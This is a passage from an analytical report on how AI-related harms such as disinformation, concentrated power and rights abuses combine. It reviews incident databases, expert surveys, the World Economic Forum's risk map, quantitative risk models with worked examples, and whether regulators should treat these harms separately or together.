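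Incident labels can hide cases in which several harms occurred together. One set of categories from the MIT catalogue of AI risks gives each incident one main type. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents with only disinformation, 40 with only a rights harm and 20 with both. If editors choose one label for each incident and divide the mixed cases evenly, the totals are 50 and 50, and the overlap disappears. Another MIT category, "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", can apply to a false video, a spying program or a campaign that uses surveillance to target false videos, so the label doesn't show whether the harms occurred together.

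News coverage can make combined harms look more common than they are. Suppose 900 events each involve one harm and 100 involve two. If journalists report 10% of the single-harm events and 50% of the two-harm events, a database built from their reports will contain 90 events with one harm and 50 with two. Combined harms would make up about 36% of the entries but only 10% of the actual events.

Censorship keeps other cases out of the database. Malian journalists who avoid security stories, for example, would not report an incident in which disinformation led the army to abuse civilians. The database may therefore contain the fewest cases where the harms reinforce each other most. Gradual concentration of power also produces few events to report.

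Editors could fix part of this problem by giving each incident several labels and recording which harm came first, how the harms are connected and how strong the evidence is. Random samples of political advertisements or public complaints would help with the rest, because they would include the many cases in which one harm did not lead to another.

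## What experts say when asked to rate AI risks

Incident databases cover only harm that has already happened, so researchers often ask experts to estimate what could happen next. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

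Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

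These are the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
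| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". These harms differ greatly in severity, since $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, while a global collapse of democracy would affect billions of people. The 18.0% estimate for power centralisation therefore covers much milder outcomes as well as the lasting dictatorship that Bales describes.

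"False information" here means falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, so it is closer to misinformation than to disinformation. On average, the experts rated it almost as severe as weapons and cyberattacks (3.44 and 3.49 out of 5), but they gave it a much lower chance of causing a catastrophe. They must therefore have thought it more likely to do serious harm short of a catastrophe.

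### Why power centralisation might persist

The experts expected mitigation to reduce the severity of all 24 risks. Even with mitigation, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. With mitigation, their estimate fell by about two fifths for power centralisation, compared with almost three fifths for competitive dynamics, the risk that AI developers or states race each other and neglect safety.

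One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Others pointed to economies of scale in computing, the advantages of access to the best models, and feedback loops between commercial and political power. A company with more computing power can build better models, earn more from them and buy more computing power. It can also use some of the profit to lobby against rules that would limit its growth.

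Safeguards inside a model do little to interrupt this loop, because a model that refuses every harmful request still makes money for its owner. Saeri and colleagues think the remedies are competition policy, labour protections and other kinds of governance. The argument about access to the best models is weaker than the others because, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, publicly available models trail the most capable ones by only a few months.

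The fall from 18% to 11% doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy. The researchers deliberately kept the description of mitigation short, so one expert may have imagined breaking up large companies and another a voluntary safety code. The scenario also applied mitigation to every risk at once, so the results can't show whether the experts thought that reducing false information would also make it harder for power to concentrate.

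### One label for each risk

The 24 categories come from MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which collects risks from existing frameworks. The latest version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. It also sorts the risks into seven domains, such as misinformation and privacy, and divides these into 24 subdomains. The average framework covered only eight of the 24, so the repository is a useful checklist of risks that people might otherwise overlook.

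Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap, but they assigned each risk only to the most relevant one. As in incident databases, single labels hide combinations of harms. The researchers say the repository doesn't capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

Saeri and colleagues likewise say that their categories "forced distinct labels" on risks that overlap or interact, such as disinformation and the loss of trust in institutions. The same event can also count towards several ratings. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, the attack could come under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

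The experts judged each risk by its effects in ten areas, including human rights, democracy and privacy. An expert who expected powerful governments to take away people's rights could therefore have included that harm in the estimate for power centralisation, while another might have thought only of financial losses. The average doesn't show how much of the 18.0% depends on a link between concentrated power and rights harms.

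### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each chance were exactly 10% and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be 0.9^18, or 15%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 85%. Using the estimates in the table for the top five risks and 10% for the other 13 raises it to 91%.

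The chance of at least one catastrophe could be much lower if the catastrophes tend to happen together. In the extreme case, the others would happen only in futures where dangerous capabilities also caused one, and the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the largest single estimate. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for this combined chance, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

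A lower chance of at least one catastrophe isn't necessarily reassuring, as power centralisation and false information show:

| How the two catastrophes are related | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | 30.8% |
| They are independent | 2.3% | 28.5% |
| False information causes a catastrophe only if power centralisation does too | 12.8% | 18.0% |

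The last row has the lowest chance of at least one catastrophe and the highest chance of both. If the two harms also made each other worse, fewer futures would contain a catastrophe, but more would contain an extremely bad one. The experts' ratings are consistent with all three rows.

Researchers could narrow the range by asking how likely one catastrophe would be if another had happened. Suppose experts said that a catastrophe from false information would raise the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation from 18% to 36%. Since the chance of the false information catastrophe is 12.8%, the chance of both would be 36% of 12.8%, or 4.6%, twice what it would be if the risks were independent. But 24 risks form 276 pairs, too many for one survey, so researchers would have to choose the most important pairs or use a model such as a Bayesian network or copula to estimate the missing answers.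 The answers also wouldn't show that one catastrophe causes the other, because a race between AI companies could cause both.

### Whether the experts' estimates are too high

Errors in the individual ratings could matter as much as the links between the catastrophes. If each of the 18 catastrophes had a 1% chance instead of 10%, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 17%.

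Self-selection may have made the ratings too high. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to spend time on a survey about its dangers. The researchers invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and only 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or joined through professional networks. Experts also rated only their own specialities, and someone who chooses to study a danger may consider it unusually serious.

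All the experts, whatever their speciality, chose their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so concern about power centralisation extends beyond the people who specialise in it. But everyone who answered had chosen to join a study of AI risk.

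The number of categories also affects this ranking. Power centralisation is a single category, while problems with information are spread over three: false information, disinformation and influence (22.1%), and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%). If the researchers had combined these three, information might have come first.

The panel also lacked people from many of the places where these harms are already severe. Of the 211 experts whose region the researchers recorded, 167 came from North America or Europe and only two from Africa. Experts who had worked under censorship in Ethiopia or Mali might have given different ratings.

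It is also unclear how well the experts can predict rare events. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. However, one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million, which would lead to lower estimates. The researchers say their results broadly agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is a loose match, since by that standard an estimate of 18% agrees with one of 1.8%.

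Superforecasters may know less about AI than specialists do, and nobody has a record of predicting global catastrophes from AI. The specialists disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, which an average can hide. If 12 of 80 experts put the chance at 80% and the other 68 put it at 7%, the average would be 18%, although none of them gave that figure. The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for errors that all the experts might share.

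### The World Economic Forum's map

The World Economic Forum asked about links between risks in the survey for its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). More than 1,300 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations responded in August and September 2025. In one part, each person saw ten risks chosen at random from a list of 33. For each one, they could name up to five other risks it was likely to trigger.

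The World Economic Forum turned the 934 people's answers into a map, with a point for each risk and lines between risks that people had connected. According to its account of the method, the map leaves out links that fewer than 25% of respondents named. About 280 people would have seen any particular risk, so a line could represent the opinions of only about 70. If everyone had chosen five consequences at random, about 16% would have named each possible link. A link at 25% is therefore more popular than chance would explain, but three quarters of the people didn't name it.

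Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year in a row. One of the strongest links was between societal polarisation and false information, a single category in the survey that covers both deliberate and unintentional falsehoods. The Forum's separate map for the harmful effects of AI includes false information, censorship and surveillance, the erosion of human rights, and inequality.

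That map doesn't include "concentration of strategic resources and technologies", the survey's closest equivalent to concentrated power. This seems to conflict with the Delphi study, in which power centralisation was among the most severe risks. The difference may be mostly in wording. The Forum's category concerns control over access and prices, not political control. The MIT category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which the Forum would count as inequality.

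The report also describes loops, such as one in which AI causes instability and surveillance helps authoritarian governments respond to it. The World Economic Forum warns that such loops could become self-reinforcing. The loops are the Forum's interpretation, because the survey asked about only one link at a time. A loop of three risks needs three links, and only about 2% of respondents, or 20 people, would have had all three risks among their ten. A loop on the map could therefore combine different people's beliefs, even if hardly anyone believed in the whole loop.

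The survey's question fits cascades, but it doesn't ask about the joint effect of two risks, so the map can't measure interaction.

### Perceived links and real ones

Some links on the map partly reflect how the risks are defined. The Forum counts censorship and surveillance as a risk only when they significantly infringe people's rights, so respondents would naturally connect them with the erosion of human rights. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" covers every kind of harm from AI, including the false information it produces.

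The link between false information and polarisation is a more substantial claim, but widespread belief in it may not provide much independent evidence, because many of the people who believe it read the same news and hear the same theories. The survey also can't rule out reverse causation, in which people already hostile to their opponents are more willing to believe and share false stories.

The 2024 edition of the report gives another reason for caution. Its respondents ranked false information as the most severe risk over the next two years, but most assessments of that year's elections found that AI had mattered little. The respondents may still have been right, because they were rating all false information and not just the kind that AI produces. But widespread concern about a risk is therefore poor evidence of how much AI adds to it.

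Expert opinion is still useful for choosing which links to study, especially where data are scarce. Researchers could also test how well experts judge links by asking them to predict the size of an effect before a study is published. They could do this for experiments, such as the one on eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and for studies of governments, such as the one on facial recognition and unrest in China. When estimating links that nobody can test directly, researchers could then give more weight to the experts who predicted well, though skill at predicting small effects might not extend to catastrophes.

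## Quantitative models of joint risk

Expert surveys estimate the chance of each harm separately, which leaves the chance of several together very uncertain. Quantitative models are meant to reduce this uncertainty by combining estimates of individual links in one calculation. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide the work into two parts. Modellers first build a scenario that traces each step from a source of danger to a harm, and then estimate how likely and how severe each step is. They found that most people who work on AI risk do one part without the other.

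| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | The failures that could cause one bad event, with a chance for each | The chance of the event, and the smallest sets of failures that cause it | The tree contains every important cause, and the failures are usually independent |
| Event tree | One starting event, and the chance that each later safeguard works | The chance of each possible outcome | The steps happen in a fixed order |
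| Bayesian network | A diagram of what affects what, and a chance for each factor given its causes | The chance of any combination, and how a policy would change it | The arrows are right and never form a loop |
| Copula | The likely values of each harm separately, and a rule for how they vary together | The chance of any combination of values | The same rule holds in extreme years |
| System dynamics | Equations for how each harm changes over time | The path of each harm | Averages are enough, and the equations stay the same |
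| Agent-based simulation | Rules or language models that control each simulated person | Patterns across the whole simulated society | Simulated people behave enough like real ones |

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to its causes. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The campaign succeeds if AI produces convincing fakes, human reviewers miss them, and either precise targeting or a platform's recommendation algorithm brings them to voters. Suppose these four events are independent and have probabilities of 80%, 50%, 30% and 40%, respectively. At least one of the two delivery routes then works 58% of the time, so the campaign's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.58, or about 23%.

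The tree also shows where to intervene. Either of two minimal sets of failures leads to the outcome, one for each delivery route, and both include reviewers missing the fakes. Better detection therefore blocks both routes, while a ban on targeting leaves the algorithmic route open.

The result depends heavily on how the modeller groups the causes. Touzet and colleagues join the causes with "and" and "or" but don't specify the grouping. If targeting or the algorithm could destabilise the election without convincing fakes, the same four probabilities give 75% instead of 23%. Raising any one of the four probabilities to 100% would change the result less than this regrouping does.

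An event tree runs forwards from a single starting event. In another of their examples, a company releases a model that can write convincing phishing messages. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences catch the attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. Multiplying the chances along a path gives the chance of the outcome at its end. Event trees suit cascades, which have a definite order, but they cannot easily represent a later harm that makes an earlier one worse.

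### A Bayesian network for three harms

A Bayesian network can represent factors that affect one another through several routes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, concentrated power affects the chance of widespread disinformation, and both affect the chance of serious rights harm. The probability of concentrated power is 0.2. The probability of widespread disinformation is 0.6 if power is concentrated and 0.3 if it is not.

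| C | D | Chance of this combination | Chance of R, given this combination | Chance of this combination and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12% | 70% | 8.4% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 40% | 3.2% |
| No | Yes | 24% | 20% | 4.8% |
| No | No | 56% | 10% | 5.6% |

The last column adds up to 22%, the overall chance of serious rights harm. The overall chance of widespread disinformation is 12% plus 24%, or 36%. If the three harms were independent but had the same overall rates, the probability of all three occurring would be 0.2 × 0.36 × 0.22, or 1.6%. In the network, that probability is 8.4%, more than five times as high.

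Most of the gap arises because concentrated power makes both of the other harms more likely, not because of interaction. On the additive scale, the interaction between C and D is 70 − 40 − 20 + 10, or 20 percentage points. Lowering the 70% to 50% removes this interaction, but all three harms still occur together 6.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% under independence. Finding the three harms together unusually often is therefore evidence of links or common causes, but not necessarily of interaction.

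The network can also estimate the effect of a policy. Serious rights harm occurs in 37% of the societies with widespread disinformation and 14% of those without it. That 23-point gap overstates the effect of disinformation, because concentrated power makes both disinformation and rights harm more likely. If a government eliminated disinformation and left the concentration of power unchanged, the chance of rights harm would fall from 22% to 16%. Eliminating concentrated power would lower it to 13%, partly by reducing disinformation.

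These predictions depend on the direction of the arrows. A modeller could reverse the arrow between concentrated power and disinformation, so that disinformation leads to concentrated power, and still choose numbers that reproduce every figure in the table exactly. Counting countries therefore can't show which network is right. But in the second network, eliminating disinformation would lower the chance of rights harm to just under 14%, because it would also prevent some concentration of power. Eliminating concentrated power would lower it to almost the same level. Finding the direction requires an experiment or an outside factor, such as the weather in the study of Chinese police purchases.

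### Copulas

A copula describes how harms vary together, but not which causes which. A common type, based on the normal distribution (bell curve), would reproduce the 12% chance of C and D together if the modeller set its correlation to about 0.43. A copula is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which harm causes the other, but it can't by itself predict how one harm would change if a government reduced the other.

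Copulas are most useful for harms that vary in degree, and the hardest part is choosing one that works for extreme years. Suppose two harms each reach an extreme level in 1% of years. They would both be extreme in the same year 0.01% of the time if they were independent, and 1% of the time if their extremes always coincided. Data from ordinary years are little help in judging which figure is closer to the truth.

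### Feedback loops

A Bayesian network can't contain a loop. If the chance of concentrated power depends on disinformation and the chance of disinformation depends on concentrated power, the calculation has nowhere to start. Modellers avoid this by making a copy of each factor for every year, so that concentrated power in 2026 affects disinformation in 2027, which affects concentrated power in 2028. Every arrow then points forward in time. They also have to estimate how much of each harm persists from one year to the next.

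System dynamics handles loops directly. In this second invented example, D and C are amounts of harm on an index:

D next year = 0.5 × D + b × C + 10

C next year = 0.9 × C + 0.1 × D + 1

Each year, half of the disinformation (D) disappears and 10 new units arrive, while concentrated power (C) fades by only a tenth. Each unit of concentrated power adds b units of disinformation. The example starts at D = 20 and C = 10, where both would stay without any links between them, and then adds the links.

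| b | D after 5 years | C after 5 years | D in the long run | C in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 33 | 21 | 140 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 37 | 22 | No limit | No limit |

At b = 0.5 the loop's gain reaches 1, so the harms never level off. But after five years C is almost the same in all three rows, so someone who measured only the concentration of power, with ordinary measurement error, could not tell a loop that levels off from one that grows forever. Disinformation differs more between the rows, but five years of good data on it would be hard to get.

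*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models AI systems that learn from public information they have already influenced. It shows that the long-run behaviour of a large network of different people can be described by two quantities, the average distortion in society and the distortion in AI. If the feedback between them is strong enough, small errors keep growing even if nobody is malicious or irrational. The paper doesn't establish that the feedback in real societies is that strong. Its model also concerns misinformation rather than disinformation, because nobody in it needs to deceive anyone.

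*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) links public trust in government decisions made with AI to the perceived intensity of controversy about them. Both are perceptions, so a system that violated people's rights without their noticing could look stable. The model also assumes that who influences whom stays the same, although people who lose trust may start listening to someone else.

Other researchers describe feedback loops only in words. In one illustration from *Expert Assessment*, AI makes targeted misinformation cheaper, and the deregulation that follows benefits the people who spread it. In another, local people lose the skills to manage their own resources and come to depend on proprietary AI, which concentrates power in its owners. Expressing the misinformation loop in equations would require estimating how much deregulation follows from a given amount of misinformation, and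 after how long.

### Simulated societies

Another approach, in line with Kasirzadeh's call for simulations, is to model people individually. In a traditional agent-based simulation, each simulated person follows a fixed rule, such as sharing a story after two friends have shared it. The researcher runs the simulation many times and observes what happens to the whole group. More recent simulations use a language model to play each person, so the simulated people can read posts and write replies.

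*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that simulated the spread of misinformation among people who differed in age, gender and personality. Encouraging comments did not significantly reduce the spread. Publicly labelling posts with accuracy scores did, and so did blocking particular influencers, especially in networks where a few accounts have most of the connections.

This result shows why a model of joint risk has to measure more than one harm. A model that measures only the spread of false stories would count blocking influencers as a success, but blocking them also restricts speech and gives power to whoever chooses the accounts to block. In Mexico, authorities in San Luis Potosí apparently used a law against AI disinformation to arrest journalists. A fuller simulation would include officials who sometimes block accurate critics, and would count the critics they silenced.

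The simulated people are also a weak point. Researchers can read a traditional agent's rule in the code, but they have to test a language model to learn how it behaves. According to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), seemingly minor design choices can change the results. A model may respond differently to the same fact when it appears as a count, a percentage or a story about a named person. Real people do this too, but not necessarily in the same way.

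Disinformation is particularly hard to simulate because it works by changing beliefs. Language models are poor at simulating how people's beliefs change, as the title of *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) indicates. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) makes a broader case against relying on these models.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend using simulations to test public institutions. They want to measure how many AI-written comments an agency can receive before it can no longer find the useful comments, and how opinions change when most people use the same model. They also want to measure how much harder a false belief becomes to correct the longer a flattering chatbot has reinforced it. They acknowledge that the simulated people inherit the language model's biases, and they want researchers to check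 simulations against real institutions.

The question about comments looks the most promising because it depends more on staff time than on psychology. A simulation of a records office could start with the staff and requests that Maricopa County had in 2019. If it failed to reproduce the delays of 2022, its predictions about AI would not be trustworthy.

### Existing models of AI risk

The most developed numerical estimates are for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian networks to model nine types of attack. Each network combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack to calculate the expected economic damage per year.

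*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains the procedure. Researchers first estimate the damage with little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had AI with a given score on a benchmark, giving a range for each answer. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a range of possible totals.

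The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. The damage rose significantly again when Murray and colleagues assumed AI that could reliably complete every task in their two benchmarks. AI has improved so much since then that the second estimate may now be more relevant. No single factor explained most of the increase, so AI seems to help attackers with both the quantity and the quality of attacks.

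These results are less reliable than the procedure suggests. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine risk models, and language models simulated experts at larger scale. The language models' probability estimates were close to the humans', but they often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers, and their estimates were more confident. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

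Cyberattacks are also easier to model than the harms in this report. Security researchers have a standard list of attackers' techniques, and much of the damage can be measured in money. Nobody has a comparable list of the steps by which a country loses its independent courts. The nine models also treat each type of attack separately, so they can't estimate how much worse a blackout would be in a country where disinformation had destroyed trust in official instructions.

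*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of harms but offers a method without results. It adapts a technique that engineers use to estimate the chance of events such as damage to a nuclear reactor's core. Assessors go through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and imagine how each could lead to harm. They then place each scenario in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood, which range from at least 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion.

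Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to make the estimates manageable and avoid false precision. They suggest estimating a scenario's likelihood by multiplying the chance that a dangerous ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. But if each chance could lie anywhere within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range.

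Their method also combines risks in a limited way. The summary reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, which keeps the worst danger visible but doesn't give the probability that at least one will happen. If an AI system has twenty independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance, that probability is 64%. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, so readers can at least see that there are twenty.

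Assessors can also look for interactions, mainly between features of one AI system, such as skilled reasoning combined with knowledge of cybersecurity. Interactions between harms in society would need a different model, because those harms may come from different AI systems or from none. Wisakanto and colleagues leave network models and feedback loops to future work. At publication, their workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and they were still planning case studies.

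*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) helps modellers decide what to include. It develops scenarios about electricity grids and social welfare and sorts the resulting risks into categories. One scenario involves "implicit social scoring", a rights harm that emerges from interactions among several AI agents, but the paper doesn't estimate its probability.

Touzet and colleagues consider AI risk modelling to be in its infancy and note that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between events. This gap is especially serious for joint risk, which consists largely of such dependencies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that few people have applied established risk methods to the most advanced AI. It lists unsolved problems but deliberately proposes no solutions. Better models could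 help with the problems that exist because scientists disagree, but not with those that exist because organisations fail to do what everyone already agrees they should.

None of these works puts disinformation, concentrated power and rights harms into one model with numbers from real data.

### Testing the guesses

Someone who built such a model today would have to guess most of the numbers. Sensitivity analysis shows which guesses matter, by changing them and recalculating the result. In the Bayesian network above, only three of the seven starting numbers affect the 8.4% chance that all three harms occur together:

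| Number changed | Range | Chance of all three harms |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of C | 10–30% | 4.2–12.6% |
| Chance of D, given C | 40–80% | 5.6–11.2% |
| Chance of R, given both | 50–90% | 6.0–10.8% |
| All three numbers at once | As above | 2.0–21.6% |

The highest value in the last row is more than ten times the lowest, although none of the individual ranges is very wide. A Monte Carlo simulation that treats every value within each range as equally likely gives a narrower range, with 90% of the results between about 4% and 15%. But this assumes that the errors in the three guesses are unrelated, and a pessimist would probably guess too high on all of them.

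A model built on inaccurate estimates can still help with a decision. In the example, eliminating concentrated power reduces the risk of rights harm by 9 percentage points, while eliminating disinformation reduces it by 6. If the chance of concentrated power were 10% instead of 20%, the two policies would be equally good, and below 10% eliminating disinformation would be better. A government choosing between them would therefore need to know only whether the true chance is above or below 10%, if the rest of the model is right.

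It is much harder to justify a single number for how much worse the harms are together. Dividing 8.4% by 1.6% gives 5.3, but this is not evidence that AI harms are 5.3 times as likely to occur together as chance would predict, because every input was invented. Readers can see this only because the inputs are on the page. A published multiplier with neither data nor a stated derivation should carry no weight, however precise it looks. Touzet and colleagues warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to trust numbers too much, especially precise ones.

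### Data that would improve the models

Counting countries could replace some guesses, but there are too few countries to do this well. Suppose a researcher had reliable data on 180 countries and 12% of them had both concentrated power and widespread disinformation, as in the network. That would be about 22 countries, and if 70% of those had serious rights harm, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 80 such countries. Following the same countries for many years would help less than it seems, because most of them change slowly.

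Existing studies can supply a few of the links in a model of joint risk. The research on Chinese police estimates how much unrest increases purchases of facial recognition, and how much those purchases reduce later surges of unrest. The eight-week chatbot experiment suggests that brief hidden arguments have little effect on opinion. But a model of power also requires an estimate of how a small shift in opinion changes the chance that a leader escapes the control of courts and voters, and no experiment has measured that.

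Wisakanto and colleagues suggest checking models by hindcasting, or testing whether they would have predicted past events. A researcher could estimate the network's numbers from data up to 2015 and use them to predict which countries suffered serious rights harm over the next ten years. The predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming that every country stays as it was. A model that failed this test shouldn't be trusted to predict the effects of AI, and even one that passed might fail now that AI has made propaganda and surveillance cheaper.

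Hindcasting also can't show which way the causal arrows point, because two networks that fit the same data equally well can predict different effects from the same policy. To test the direction, modellers would have to publish their predictions before a government breaks up a media company or bans police facial recognition, and then compare them with what happens to the other harms.

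## Whether to regulate these harms separately or together

Governments must write rules for AI without the data needed to model the joint risk of these harms reliably. One option is separable treatment, in which regulators assess and regulate each harm on its own, as if the others were fixed. An election authority might deal with disinformation, a competition authority with power concentration and a privacy commissioner with surveillance. The other option is layered treatment, in which regulators assess the harms together across individuals, institutions and society, and estimate how likely several safeguards are to fail at once.

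### The argument for assessing harms together

The argument for layered treatment depends on the harms interacting, on separate assessments missing the interaction, and on a joint assessment being able to find and reduce it. It also depends on the easily overlooked premise that the damage prevented outweighs the burden of a more complicated process.

There is limited evidence that the harms interact. Chinese police reduced surges of unrest most where they had both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, but that is an interaction between two surveillance tools. Nobody has measured an interaction between disinformation and concentrated power. Cascades, in which one harm leads to another, are better documented. For example, Uganda's government blocked Facebook after the company suspended accounts linked to the government. Cascades also give regulators a reason to look beyond a single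 harm, so the case for regulating the harms together could hold even if true interactions turned out to be rare.

Whether separate assessments miss an interaction depends on what each regulator assumes about the other harm. In the earlier example of a cancelled election, regulators who each assume the other harm is absent will expect disinformation to add 1 percentage point to the risk and concentrated power to add 2, for a total of 3. But together the two harms add 5 points, raising the risk from 1% to 6%.

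The error reverses if the country already has both harms and each regulator assumes the other harm will remain. Removing disinformation alone would lower the risk from 6% to 3%, and removing concentrated power alone would lower it from 6% to 2%. These reductions total 7 percentage points, but removing both harms would lower the risk by only 5, because both regulators have counted the interaction. If each point is worth €1 billion, they might spend €7 billion for a benefit worth €5 billion.

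Regulators who assess each harm separately are most likely to miss a danger when their assumptions are out of date. For example, a city might approve police cameras while disinformation is rare and never reconsider the decision after disinformation spreads. Regular reviews would correct much of this problem without merging the regulators.

The Grok case gives some support to the claim that a joint assessment can find dangerous combinations. Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had assessed parts of their image service but overlooked the danger of combining them. Someone looking at both the chatbot and the public network could have noticed that danger before the launch without calculating any probabilities, though measuring an interaction would be much harder.

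### The risk fragmentation problem

Kasirzadeh argues that AI risk researchers have split into groups that assess different dangers in different terms. Some write about social and ethical risks, others about catastrophic, extreme or existential ones. She calls this "the risk fragmentation problem". She says that even together, these approaches don't cover every risk, "leaving dangerous blind spots where risks can accumulate unnoticed".

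Frameworks for social harms such as discrimination operate separately from frameworks for catastrophes, and assessments of immediate risks rarely connect with studies of long-term effects. Each field also has its own methods and vocabulary, so people who could act on a warning from another field may never hear it.

Part of the explanation is historical. Writers on existential risk mostly thought about agents that learn by trial and error, while ethics researchers studied many other kinds of AI. Several prominent writers on existential risk also belong to movements such as effective altruism, which some ethics researchers distrust. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias, because hers were not existentially serious.

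Governments also differ in how they regulate risk. From the 1960s to the 1980s, American agencies preferred to compare costs and benefits numerically, which can leave out harms that are hard to price. Environmental law relies more on public participation, which works badly for harms that nobody has noticed yet. The EU's AI Act sorts activities by level of risk, while other systems leave companies to manage risk internally.

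Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that many small harms could accumulate into a catastrophe gives these groups a reason to share their findings. She proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and exchange data, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. A central authority, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, would oversee the most advanced AI.

Her diagnosis combines two problems that need different solutions. The first is that nobody assesses a particular harm, which a new rule for that harm can fix. The second is that interactions between harms can go unnoticed even when every harm has its own regulator. Her evidence that the frameworks are separate is also stronger than her evidence that harm has built up between them. The Grok case is the closest example, but that gap arose within one corporate group, so better communication between academic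 fields wouldn't have closed it.

Ziosi and colleagues find a similar problem in the safety frameworks of AI developers. Developers decide whether each risk is acceptable, but a method for judging the total risk is often "absent or left implicit". There is no agreed way to add a privacy violation to a financial loss, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a release.

Many developers also judge "marginal risk", the extra risk compared with a baseline such as their previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a company allows each new model to be up to 5% riskier than the last. After ten releases, the risk could be 63% higher even though every model stayed within the limit. Kasirzadeh fears this kind of unnoticed accumulation, but it can happen with a single harm, and a fixed baseline would prevent it.

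### Safeguards that share a weakness

Layered treatment also requires an estimate of how often safeguards fail together. Suppose three safeguards protect voters from a forged video of an opposition leader: an AI model may refuse to make it, a regulator may order its removal, and a newspaper may expose it. If each fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time.

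Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the ruling party puts pressure on the developer, the regulator and the newspaper at once, and that each safeguard then fails half the time. To keep its average failure rate at 10%, each must fail about 5.6% of the time when there is no pressure. Someone who tested the safeguards separately over many years would find them exactly as reliable as before. But the chance that all three fail together is now

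0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.056³ ≈ 1.3%

This is about 13 times as high as before, and almost all of it comes from the periods of pressure. The same calculation shows which improvements help most:

| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1.27% |
| Add a fourth safeguard with the same weakness | 0.63% |
| Replace one with a safeguard that the party can't influence and that fails 20% of the time | 0.56% |
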